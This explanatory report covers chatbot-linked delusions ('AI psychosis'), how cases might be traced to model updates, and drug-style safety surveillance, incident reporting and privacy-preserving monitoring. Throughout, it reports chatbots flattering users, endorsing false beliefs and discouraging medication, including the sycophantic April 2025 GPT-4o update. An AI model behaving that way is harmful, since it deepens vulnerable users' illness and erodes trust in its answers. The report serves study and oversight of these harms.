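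In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, 62 per cent of respondents said AI psychosis was misleadingly named but concerning, 20 per cent said it was simply concerning and under 9 per cent said it was overblown. Only 97 people took part, all connected with a society for digital psychiatry. The survey also reports that a third had met a patient using AI for mental health, but respondents were actually asked whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced.

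A special report discussed by Psychiatric News makes a preliminary proposal for a firmer label, a new syndrome called "AI-induced psychosis". An agreed name and code would make cases much easier to count. The Danish researchers had to search for 22 spellings because doctors had neither. But doctors may then record the chatbot as the cause because the label implies it, and the rising count could be mistaken for evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

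The evidence that chatbots play a causal role comes mostly from transcripts. These show chatbots endorsing false beliefs and discouraging treatment, often before the patient reached hospital, and in a few cases the patient had no earlier illness. Patients also acted on what they read, for example by refusing medication. Even if a chatbot does not cause a psychosis, it can prolong it or make it more dangerous.

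Sceptics point to other possible causes, since the published patients had often taken drugs or stimulants, gone without sleep or been bereaved. Delusions have long featured the technology of their day, from radio to satellites, and Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, note that they often reflect the themes of their society. Psychosis may also lead people to use chatbots, rather than the reverse. People in its early stages tend to sleep badly, withdraw from friends and search for hidden meanings, and a chatbot is available to them all night. The high share of first episodes at Vanderbilt fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that early illness makes people vulnerable to chatbots. The share may also be high because doctors ask new patients more questions.

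Both explanations can be true. An unwell person may seek out a chatbot that then makes the illness worse, and most of the Vanderbilt cases fit this pattern. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review from August 2026, concludes that existing evidence can suggest how this might happen but cannot establish that it does.

Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause of the woman's delusions about her brother. But he does not conclude that users are to blame. In a reply to Pierre and colleagues' report, *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, Jutla argues that the problem lies less in individual products than in the "AI" paradigm around them. If he is right, comparing two versions of a chatbot would miss much of the harm, because it would be present in both.

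### Which version was the patient using?

To attribute a delusion to a model regression, one needs to know which version the person was talking to when the belief took hold, but the clinical literature rarely includes this information.

| Source | What it records about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Danish hospital notes | "ChatGPT" or "chatbot" |
| Bergson and colleagues | ChatGPT in 15 of 28 cases, and the date of the note |
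| Chung and colleagues | ChatGPT in 51 of 71 articles |
| Moore and colleagues | GPT-4o in 81 per cent of chats and GPT-5 in 12 per cent, but no model identified for nine of 19 people |
| Shah and Morrin | ChatGPT-4o, with a transcript |

A case report that names only "GPT-4o" doesn't show whether the patient used the flattering update of April 2025 or a version before or after it. The dates of the conversations can narrow this down a little. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe a 29-year-old mother who asked ChatGPT for marriage advice in March 2025 and came to believe that her true partner was a "guardian" from another plane. Her conversations began before the April update, so the update cannot have started them, but it could have made them worse.

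The most suggestive evidence on timing comes from Vanderbilt, where doctors documented 24 of the 28 cases after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. That period made up about 57 per cent of the study, so an even spread would have produced about 16. But GPT-4o may not explain the excess. ChatGPT's audience grew several times over in the same period, and from August 2025 many users were on GPT-5. Doctors were also reading about "AI psychosis" in the newspapers and had begun to ask patients about it. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

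Researchers could hardly use hospital records to detect the effects of an update as short-lived as the one in April 2025, which was in use for about five days. After May 2024, Vanderbilt recorded roughly one case a month, or about 0.17 of a case every five days. Even if the update had made such cases ten times as common, the hospital would have expected only one or two, too few to distinguish from chance. Many delusions also take longer to develop than a single version stays in use. For example, the 13-year-old's messages covered three months.

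Linking cases to a model update would take information that nobody now holds in one place. The patient or the family has the conversations and may know when the strange beliefs began. Doctors know about earlier illness, drugs and sleep. Only the company knows which model and system prompt produced each reply, whether the user was in a test group, and how many similar people were using each version. Without those user numbers, case counts can't be compared between versions. Ten cases on a new version and five on the old one would suggest a regression if each version had a million users, but an improvement if the new version had four million and the old one had one million.

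*DelusionEval* replayed saved messages to another model, which requires only the transcript. Shah and Morrin's patient tried this informally after he recovered, by giving the same prompt to a different language model. It suggested that he speak to a doctor or another healthcare professional. One prompt is a very small test and can't show whether he would have followed the advice.

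## Drug-safety surveillance as a model for chatbots

Drug regulators have long faced the same difficulty. Patients, doctors and manufacturers each know part of what happened when a drug causes a side effect, but none sees enough cases to recognise a pattern. Regulators therefore collect reports from all three, screen them for unusual clusters, and check these against health records. Several researchers and public bodies want a similar system for chatbots.

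### How regulators watch medicines

Trials before approval are too small to find rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms 1 patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has about a 26 per cent chance of including at least one case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore keeps collecting reports of side effects after it approves a drug. Doctors and patients report voluntarily, and manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system to replace seven older databases, which together handled about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, devices and other products.

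A person reporting a possible drug harm doesn't have to show that the drug caused it. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, define an adverse event as any untoward medical occurrence associated in time with the use of a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. They reserve "adverse drug reaction" for cases with reasonable cause to suspect the drug. Doctors would report very little if they had to establish the cause first, and a single case is rarely enough to establish it.

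Reports are useful only if staff can group them. The FDA codes each event with a standard medical dictionary, so staff can group one doctor's "hearing voices" with another's "auditory hallucinations." US law also requires the agency to screen the reports and publish its criteria for posting possible signals of risk, as the FDA explains on its page of recent signals.

### Screening reports for a signal

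Suppose a health agency has 1,200 reports about one chatbot, and 200 of them concern its newest version.

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest version | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other versions | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Drug-safety staff would ask whether delusions make up an unusually large share of the reports on the newest version. The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

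(30 / 200) / (60 / 1,000) = 0.15 / 0.06 = 2.5

The reporting odds ratio compares delusions with all other reports instead of with the total:

(30 / 170) / (60 / 940) ≈ 2.8

Regulators find both ratios convenient because they can calculate them without knowing how many people use each version. A common rule treats a proportional ratio of at least 2 as worth a closer look if it is based on at least three reports and is too large to attribute to chance. The example meets this rule, since the plausible range for its odds ratio is about 1.7 to 4.4, entirely above 1.

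This is a signal rather than proof, because the ratios describe reports, not users. If the newest version were no worse than the others, 12 of its 200 reports would normally concern delusions. But if a newspaper story about that version made people 2.8 times as likely to report a delusion, the agency would receive about 33 reports of delusions and the same 188 others, and the share would again be 15 per cent.

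The ratio can also hide a real regression. If the newest version annoys people with its cold tone, as GPT-5 did, and 500 of them complain, the 30 delusion reports make up only 4.3 per cent of 700 reports. The proportional ratio falls to 0.7 even though the same number of people have delusions. A version that doubled every kind of harm would still have a ratio of 1.

An agency that makes many comparisons will also find some signals by chance. Screening 20 versions for 50 kinds of harm takes 1,000 comparisons, and about 25 of them would exceed the usual threshold for a signal even if all the versions were equally safe.

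### Checking a signal against health records

Once regulators have a signal, they need to know how often the harm occurs. They find out through active surveillance, which means looking for cases instead of waiting for reports. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) lists the FDA's Sentinel System among the main tools for this in the United States. Sentinel draws on the records of insurers and health systems, which keep their own data. The FDA sends them all the same query, and they return summary results, such as how many patients took a drug and how many of those later went to hospital with a particular problem. The agency can then compare these patients with similar patients who took something else.

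The blood thinner dabigatran shows why this second step matters. After it reached the American market in 2010, the FDA received far more reports of serious bleeding for it than for warfarin, the older drug it competed with. In 2012 the agency checked records through a pilot version of Sentinel and found that bleeding was no more common among new users of dabigatran than among new users of warfarin. Doctors had known for decades that warfarin causes bleeding and seldom reported it. A later, larger FDA study did find more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran than with warfarin, but less in the brain. A new chatbot version could easily attract more reports just because it is new.

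The closest thing to active surveillance of chatbots so far is the search of 578,058 hospital records by Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt. The two people who classified the notes agreed 86 per cent of the time. Researchers could use Sentinel to answer a question about dabigatran because insurers know who took the drug. Vanderbilt does not know which of its patients use chatbots, so Bergson and colleagues could count cases but could not compare users with non-users, or users of one version with users of another. They recommend that psychiatric staff routinely ask about AI use and that future studies include chat logs.

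### Where the comparison breaks down

Doctors don't prescribe general chatbots, so pharmacies and insurers have no record of who used them. The developer does have a record, often timed to the second, and knows which version wrote each reply. In principle, it could monitor its product more closely than any drug manufacturer can. But it doesn't know what happened to users afterwards, and Reiter complains in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that companies treat their usage data and user feedback as commercially sensitive and don't share them.

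Drug-safety surveillance tracks products whose contents stay the same from month to month, whereas OpenAI changed GPT-4o five times in a year, sometimes without announcing it. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records a long argument among experts on mental health chatbots about how to monitor products that keep changing. Two speakers from MIT thought traditional monitoring was inadequate for such products and wanted independent researchers to have the access to test them continuously. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought evaluating them was nearly impossible for the understaffed FDA. Nicholas Jacobson, who developed a therapy chatbot at Dartmouth, suggested that developers do the repeated testing and the FDA audit their methods.

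Jacobson's division of labour seems the most workable, since only the developer knows when the model has changed. But it lets the company that wants to release an update judge it first. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical devices through a plan in which the manufacturer describes future software changes in advance. Such a plan suits planned adjustments better than unexpected personality changes like the one in April 2025.

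Drugs come in fixed doses, so regulators can compare patients on 20 milligrams with patients on 10. Chatbot users choose how much they use, and unhappy people may use more. It is also unclear whether to measure dose in messages, hours, nights without sleep, or months of remembered conversation. If an update keeps people talking twice as long and twice as many of them develop delusions, the rate per user doubles but the rate per hour of conversation stays the same. The update should be judged by the rate per user, because it caused the extra hours.

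Drug researchers can usually compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who took a different drug or none. Roughly half of American adults do not use chatbots, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a JCOTS report for Virginia's legislature, but they probably differ from users in age, work and health. Comparing versions of a chatbot is harder still, because an update usually reaches everybody within days and leaves no unexposed group. Developers could create one by releasing the update slowly or withholding it from some users, an option that drug regulators seldom have once a medicine is on sale.

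Publicity affects drugs too, but chatbots receive far more of it. Abesadze and colleagues list ChatGPT and Character AI as the products most often implicated in cases reported in the press. That may be because they are the most harmful, or only because they are the most used and written about.

Few clinicians ask about chatbots, though young people especially use them for the same problems that bring patients to a clinic. A November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the US government's audit office, reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 sought mental health advice from a chatbot in 2025. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a review of the clinical risks, recommends that doctors ask every patient with new psychosis what they use chatbots for, how far they trust them, and whether use clusters around sleeplessness or drugs. If hospitals adopted this advice, recorded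 cases would jump within months, and it would look as if the chatbot version then in use had become worse. To tell the two apart, an agency would have to compare hospitals that had started asking with hospitals that had not.

Even with a prescription record, some harm would be hard to see. Omachonu and colleagues observe that the side effects of psychiatric drugs are often subjective, slow to appear and difficult to separate from the illness. The same is true of delusions and emotional dependence, the chatbot harms people most want to track.

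Still, the drug model has one large advantage over ratings because people other than the user can report harm. The man who believes he has finished the first level of enlightenment will not complain about the chatbot that told him so, but his doctor or sister can. Reports will miss errors that nobody notices, such as a spreadsheet formula that skips a row, and harms too small to report, such as ten minutes of lost sleep.

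### The databases that exist

Reports of harm are currently scattered. In 2026 Reiter asked colleagues what data existed on real harms from health chatbots, and found no legal duty to report them comparable with the duty for medicines and medical devices. He describes two websites that collect cases voluntarily. The Human Line Project publishes accounts from people affected and from the media. The AI Incident Database is much larger and covers all kinds of AI harm, but is less carefully edited. Reiter points out that most people have never heard of either site, so coverage is very uneven.

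The OECD's monitor works from press reports, so it covers only what journalists choose to report. All three collections will probably include a death that led to a lawsuit, but they will miss a case in which a man stopped speaking to his sister.

These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but nearly useless for comparing versions, because they lack user numbers and often don't record the version. The ratios wouldn't help either, because with a few dozen reports of delusions spread over many products and years, most versions would have one or none.

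### Proposals for a better system

The most detailed general proposal is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. It recommends a government-run system of adverse event reporting. The system's designers would have to decide which events count, what information a report contains, who must or may report, and who receives the results.

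Bommasani and colleagues propose mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. They would start with a short list of tightly defined harms and widen it as reports came in, because trivial reports overwhelmed some earlier systems in other fields. They also suggest that developers who test thoroughly before release and publish a summary could be exempt from some mandatory reporting. This exemption seems risky for chatbots. OpenAI tested its April 2025 update before release, and a system that excused it from reporting for that reason would have missed the same harm its tests missed. Bommasani and colleagues say that reporting complements randomised trials and large studies but cannot replace them.

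Psychiatrists have proposed versions closer to the drug model. *Digital Adverse Events* would define such an event as an unintended negative outcome associated in time with using a digital system. As in drug reporting, the definition doesn't require proof that the system caused the outcome. The paper would classify each event on five scales, one of which covers features of the system. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) recommends adapting the Yellow Card scheme, through which British patients and doctors report side effects to the medicines regulator. It also recommends that regulators make the monitoring compulsory and that developers give families a way to report.

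*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* goes further by proposing an equivalent of active surveillance. Clinicians would file brief reports of episodes they suspected a chatbot had contributed to. Patients who agreed would donate their transcripts, and researchers would link these to health records of admissions, medication changes, self-harm and detention under mental health law. The aim is to move "from anecdotes to denominators and effect sizes". The same volunteers could also take part in supervised experiments comparing chatbot settings, such as different levels of sycophancy.

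This proposal would provide both a transcript and an outcome for the same person, which the Vanderbilt study lacked. But it would supply the denominators needed to calculate rates of harm only if the pool included people who used chatbots and came to no harm. If researchers recruit mainly from patients already in trouble, they will learn a lot about how such episodes develop, but not how often an update causes them. A random sample of users would fix this, but it would have to be very large to detect rare harms.

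In letters that Reynolds dates to 22 April 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) asked Congress to require continuing safety monitoring of mental health chatbots and reporting of adverse events. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) joined in a response to the US government that asked for compulsory reporting of safety protocols and test results, and for a trusted third party to evaluate the chatbots.

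### The rules so far

The FDA has discussed safety surveillance for chatbots more than it has regulated it. In November 2025, its advisory committee considered chatbots designed to treat mental illness. Members wanted clear ways for clinicians and patients to report adverse events, and wanted companies to watch for drifting performance and excessive use. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) adds that monitoring data might include patients' symptoms and how much they use the product over time.

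The chair had opened the meeting by excluding widely available general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, in which the public was already confiding. The FDA had by then authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none applied generative AI to mental health. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a publication of the consumer group Public Citizen, reported that the agency had still approved no psychotherapy chatbot by early February 2026. The committee was therefore designing surveillance for products that did not yet exist.

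Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) told the FDA in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that everyday use of chatbots for emotional support disrupts the agency's usual notion of a product's "intended use". Intended use determines whether a product counts as a medical device, so a company can avoid device regulation by not claiming to treat anyone. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" of generative AI in patient care and asked for comments (Reuter, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*).

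American states have moved faster. JCOTS counted about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July. Most of the bills include reporting requirements for operators, such as an annual report on safety measures and adverse incidents. JCOTS warns that long lists of exemptions may leave mainstream chatbots uncovered, that no agency is responsible for clarifying vague wording, and that the attorneys general who enforce the laws have too few staff.

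An annual total also makes regressions hard to detect. Suppose a company releases five versions in a year, each in use for the same time, and one of them doubles the number of incidents. The year's total rises by a fifth, and a regulator could not tell from it whether one version was bad, the company had gained users, or it had started looking harder for incidents.

Virginia has not passed such a law. One advantage of the options JCOTS sets out for it is that they would produce two independent counts, which could be checked against each other. Companies would report incidents and user complaints to state health agencies, and the state would separately collect data from local mental health services on crises linked to digital products. If complaints to companies stayed flat while local services saw more cases, there would be reason to investigate the difference.

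The best-known incident rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, or certain other grave damage. Providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk must report these incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if somebody has died. Most general chatbots fall outside the high-risk class, and the main duties for that class do not yet apply. Under a separate provision, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

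The definition makes these rules quite different from drug reporting, because a company has to judge what caused the harm before it knows whether it must report. That is easy with an explosion, but with a man who had taken mushrooms, barely slept for six nights and talked to ChatGPT throughout, a company could honestly conclude that the drugs were responsible and report nothing. If fifty companies or hospitals reasoned the same way about fifty patients, there would be no reports in which to find a pattern.

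### Burden, false alarms and lawsuits

Reporting systems are expensive if the authorities read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues mention an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will need billions of dollars over ten years to run mandatory cyber-incident reporting, though they think the benefits probably far exceed this. The FDA's seven old databases cost about $37 million a year, or about $6 a report. That covered running the systems but not investigating the cases.

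The number of reports depends almost entirely on how a reportable event is defined. If OpenAI had to file a report every week on each of the 560,000 users it estimated to show possible signs of psychosis or mania, it would file 29 million a year, nearly five times as many as the FDA received about everything it regulates. Requiring reports only when a user, relative or clinician said that somebody had been hospitalised, injured or killed would keep the number manageable, but the agency would miss nearly all the milder harms.

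AI could help sort the reports, but only partly. Kim and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of language models in drug safety and found that the models were better at picking out events from text than at judging their causes. In studies of drug interactions, models often caught the real problems but also raised many false alarms. They would therefore suit a first pass before people read the reports.

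Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, the maker of Ash, objected more broadly at the FDA meeting, arguing that well-designed wellness products carry little risk, existing rules already deal with the main dangers, and prescriptive new regulation is unnecessary. A reporting duty is a modest response, since the maker of a product that harms few people would have little to report.

Legal exposure is probably companies' strongest objection. The law firm Reed Smith warned drug and device makers that plaintiffs' experts can also use the FDA's new public dashboard. A chatbot company already facing lawsuits over delusions and suicide would be giving its opponents a count of reports that they could wrongly present as proof. The company that looked hardest for harm would also report the most and appear the most dangerous. Comparing versions of one company's product largely avoids that unfairness, unlike comparing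 companies.

In aviation, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the regulator, and some reporting schemes give limited immunity from enforcement to people who come forward. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that AI incident reports could likewise stay confidential, with officials passing anonymised findings to other developers. However, families would not see the reports. Publishing the number of reports for each version while keeping individual cases private would be a reasonable compromise.

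Companies may fail to report harms even when the law requires it. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of vaccine reactions, and they expect reporting to work best for risks that companies and regulators both want to remove. Both want to remove broken code, but it is much less clear that both want to remove flattery that brings users back every day.

### What a report must contain

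A regulator needs less information to catch bad updates than a doctor needs to treat a patient, but it needs some details that doctors rarely record.

| Item | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The version, or enough detail for the company to look it up | Nobody can compare versions |
| The dates of the conversations and of the first symptoms | A version may take the blame for trouble that began before it |
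| What happened, in standard terms | Similar cases do not group together |
| How much the person used the chatbot, and whether that had changed | Heavy use before the update looks like an effect of it |
| Drugs, sleep and earlier illness | Other causes stay hidden |
| Who is reporting, and what prompted them | A burst of publicity looks like a burst of harm |

The company also has to report how many people used each version and for how long. An agency could then calculate rates instead of relying on the reporting ratios.

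Errors in the first item, the model version, can hide a safety signal. In the invented example, 200 reports belong to the newest version and 1,000 to the others. Suppose people assign 100 reports from each group to the other. The newest version then appears to have 21 delusions in 200 reports, or 10.5 per cent, and the others 69 in 1,000, or 6.9 per cent. The proportional ratio drops from 2.5 to 1.5, and the signal disappears under the common rule. If every report says only "ChatGPT", the versions can't be compared at all.

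Patients can't be expected to know which version of a chatbot they used, and the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning had to guess it from the dates. A reporting button inside the chatbot could attach the version automatically. Each saved conversation could also carry a short code, like the lot number on a vaccine vial, for a doctor or relative to copy into a report made elsewhere. *An Echo Chamber of One* suggests secure logs or digitally signed answers that investigators could consult after an incident, and compares them to a flight recorder. If a person has used several versions over some months, the report should list them all, as drug reports list every medicine the patient was taking.

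If the version is missing, the date is the best substitute, provided the company publishes a log of its changes, including changes to the system prompt. But the date doesn't always identify the version. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its flattering update, so two people who talked to GPT-4o on the evening of 28 April 2025 may have been using different versions, and only OpenAI could have looked up which version each person used.

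## Privacy and consent limits on following users

A company that can look up which version of a chatbot someone used can also look up what that person told it. To learn what happened to the person afterward, the company would have to keep the conversation longer, link it to their later conversations, or ask someone else about them. Each step would give better evidence about the update but also reveal more about the person.

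*Who's in Charge?*, a study at Anthropic, was limited by privacy restrictions to single conversations. If a man asked Claude about his sister's remark one week and wrote the next week that he had stopped taking her calls, the researchers could not connect the two. To measure trends over a year, they used rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for too short a time, but raters are a small and unusual group.

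### How long companies keep conversations

| Chatbot | Ordinary conversations | Conversations the user has rated |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Kept until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training |
| Claude | Up to five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | Whole conversation kept for up to five years |
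| Gemini | 18 months, unless the user chooses another period | Up to three years, along with the last 24 hours of chats if the user has switched history off |

OpenAI explains its ChatGPT rules in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic explains its Claude rules in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) and *Is my data used for model training?*, and Google explains its Gemini rules in *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Microsoft stores Copilot conversations for 18 months by default. OpenAI and Microsoft train on conversations unless the user opts out, while Anthropic has made each user choose whether to allow this.

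Companies keep some troubling conversations for longer. According to its *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic may keep a chat for up to two years if its safety systems flag the chat as breaking the company's rules. This usually wouldn't cover chats in which a chatbot flatters a user into a delusion, because the user has broken no rule.

Suppose the tenant declined to let Anthropic train on her chats. If she hadn't rated the answer about her notice, Anthropic would have deleted it before the landlord's letter arrived six weeks later. Because she gave it a thumbs-up, Anthropic keeps it for years, but removes her user ID before using the rating and does not combine it with her other conversations. The company would then have no way to connect the answer or her approval to her later complaint about the deposit. This protects her privacy well, but it also means the record kept longest is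 the least useful for detecting delayed harm.

Users have some reason to doubt that a promise about data will last. Until September 2025, a court order in a lawsuit brought by The New York Times required OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see. MacRumors (2025) reported that Meta offered no way to opt out, though it excluded health and other sensitive topics from ad targeting and did not apply the change in the EU or UK. Users who know this may hesitate to tell a chatbot how their last month has gone, even for safety research.

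### What the law permits

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that people's rights do not outweigh. Google relies on legitimate interest when it uses data to improve Gemini and keep it safe. The company must also collect data for stated purposes and not reuse them for incompatible ones. Scientific research counts as compatible if the researchers take suitable precautions.

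The GDPR gives health data stronger protection, forbidding their use unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a research exception grounded in EU or national law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. A classifier that marks an account as showing signs of mania therefore probably creates health data, even if the user only wrote about a business idea. People can withdraw consent at any time, so researchers running a six-month study should expect to lose some participants.

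The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines, which Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) uses as its standard, set three tests for anonymity. Nobody should be able to single out one person's record, link it to information about that person held elsewhere, or infer something specific about them. Following a user means linking records about one person, so the data cannot be anonymous during the study, although the results can be.

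The main US health-privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and firms that handle records for them. It does not normally cover what someone tells a general chatbot. Some states have filled part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies to get consent before collecting more health data than a requested service needs, and it counts health facts that an algorithm infers from other information as health data. If a chatbot asked a Washington resident whether last month's headache advice had worked, the company would probably need her consent first. The act exempts some public-interest research that an independent ethics board oversees. Nevada has a similar law.

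### When a product test becomes research on people

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer positive posts from friends and others fewer negative ones. The researchers, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, counted the emotional words these users wrote and published the results in 2014. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was about 0.1 percentage points lower. The effect on any one person was tiny, but the researchers noted that across Facebook it would alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

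The Facebook experiment caused an outcry because nobody had asked the users for permission. The researchers relied on users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had seen only results. The journal later published a statement of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out.

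US federal research rules define research as systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and they mostly apply to institutions that receive federal money. They do not cover a company that tests two versions of a product to decide which to sell. OpenAI could therefore give some users a more flattering chatbot in April 2025 without asking anyone's permission, as companies do with ordinary updates. If it had also sent those users a depression questionnaire and published the answers, many people would have called that an experiment on the vulnerable, even though the questionnaire was the part of the test that could have protected them.

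Public attitudes to experiments add to these limits. Meyer, Heck and colleagues found in 2019 that people often judged a randomised comparison of two policies less acceptable than imposing either policy on everybody, even when they objected to neither. A developer that releases an update to all its users may therefore attract less criticism than one that withholds it from some users to find out whether it causes harm.

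Still, Facebook's critics had a point that applies to chatbots. Ethical review exists because researchers who want a result are poor judges of the risk to others. Whether a test needs review should depend on how much it could affect people and how much it reveals about them, whatever the company intends to do with the results. An ethics board should review a change to how a chatbot answers people in distress, or a study that follows them for months, but it doesn't need to review a test of button colours.

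### Grouped summaries of conversations

The least intrusive way to learn from conversations is to study them in aggregate. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool Anthropic built to do this, now called Anthropic Insights.

| Step | What happens | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extract facets | A model notes a few features, such as "asks about notice on a rented flat", and omits private details | Her wording and the facts of her case |
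| Cluster | Software converts each note into numbers and groups similar ones | Unusual conversations that fit no group well |
| Check size | The tool drops groups with too few accounts or conversations | Rare problems |
| Describe | A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary | Differences within the group |
| Audit | Another model removes any group whose summary contains private information | Whole groups, sometimes for one detail |

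The tool then arranges the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse. On 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, it identified the right category 94 per cent of the time. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a developer could afford to do so for every update.

The size check is the tool's main limitation as a detector of harm. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations and an update causes a serious failure in 1 conversation in 100,000. A sample of 250,000 would contain two or three such failures, and the tool would discard them or absorb them into a larger group. The company would need to sample about 5 million conversations to expect 50 failures, and they would meet the minimum only if they all landed in the same group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is of little use for rare but grave cases and that it doesn't cover what people do after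 their conversations.

For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum sizes and the audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results to accounts. The company can therefore already connect a pattern to a person when it suspects abuse of the product, but it has chosen not to do so for research.

In spring 2026, three outside groups each used the tool to study roughly 250,000 conversations (Anthropic, 2026). For the evaluation group METR, Anthropic chose a period that included a model release, so that METR could compare how much time programmers saved before and after it. A similar study could compare signs of harm before and after a release, though without random assignment. Each study drew a fresh sample, so nobody could follow the same users from one study to the next. Anthropic says it would reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting research that followed users this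 way.

Nobody reads the underlying conversations, so errors are hard to catch. The answers from the model that analyzes them depend on how researchers word their questions. If a question requires the model to name a fault in every conversation, it will name one even where there is none. This matters less when a company compares two chatbot versions with the same question, unless a change in style between the versions affects how the model answers that question.

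For the pilot, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published results and failed, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will also hide more of the rare problems. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, found that private health details could leak from a local copy of the tool run on invented medical chats, so its safeguards do not formally guarantee privacy.

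### Adding noise to the counts

Differential privacy does provide a formal guarantee. It limits how much any one person's data can change the chance of any published result:

chance of a result with her data ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without her data

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. Including one user's data can raise or lower the chance of any given result by a factor of at most 2.7 at ε = 1, and at most 1.1 at ε = 0.1. To protect a count of people this way, the company adds random noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε.

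The hypothetical A/B test for a rare harm compared about 24 harmed people in one group with about 47 in the other. Chance alone gives that gap a standard deviation of about 8, so a gap of 23 stands out. With ε = 1, the privacy noise added to each count has a standard deviation of only 1.4, which makes almost no difference. With ε = 0.1, it is 14, which raises the gap's standard deviation to about 22, and the test could no longer reliably detect the doubling of harm.

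Each additional count a company publishes about the same people also weakens their privacy. If the company publishes twenty counts and wants a combined ε of 1, the simplest accounting gives each count an ε of 0.05, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of about 28. A company that wants to check many harms therefore has to choose which ones matter before it looks at the data.

Privacy is even harder to protect when one person has many conversations. According to *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), the existing method for summarising chats, *Urania* (2025), protects a single conversation but not everything a user has written. *Urania* reports only keywords that several conversations share. Its reports might include "landlord" and "deposit", but would probably omit that the chatbot had given the wrong notice period.

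Differential privacy adds noise to results, which protects people from anyone who reads those results. Someone still has to hold the original records, and the noise does not stop that holder from keeping them too long or misusing them.

### Asking people to take part

A company can follow people much more closely if they consent. Anthropic may combine what volunteers tell its automated interviewer with grouped summaries of their Claude usage, and may compare the answers of people who take part more than once. This is a small version of the panel a holdback test would need, and it can show how someone's views change over time, which a single transcript can't.

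Donated transcripts keep the detail that grouped summaries remove, but they also contain information about other people. A man who donates his conversations about his sister gives researchers details of her alleged failings and illnesses, and perhaps her name, without her consent. Removing names helps, but anyone who knows the family could still recognise her.

Transcripts are also weaker evidence about health than they seem. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, written by clinicians, argues that two people can write similar words in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. It recommends that researchers ask people soon after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how they slept that night.

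Linking chatbot use to health records would answer some of these questions without relying on anyone's opinion. A trusted third party could keep the two sides apart:

1. The company sends the third party a coded identifier for each consenting user, and the version that user was assigned.
2. A health service sends the same kind of coded identifier for those users, with any psychiatric admissions and their dates.
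3. The third party matches the codes, deletes them, and gives researchers a table of versions and admissions.
4. The company receives only the number of admissions on each version.

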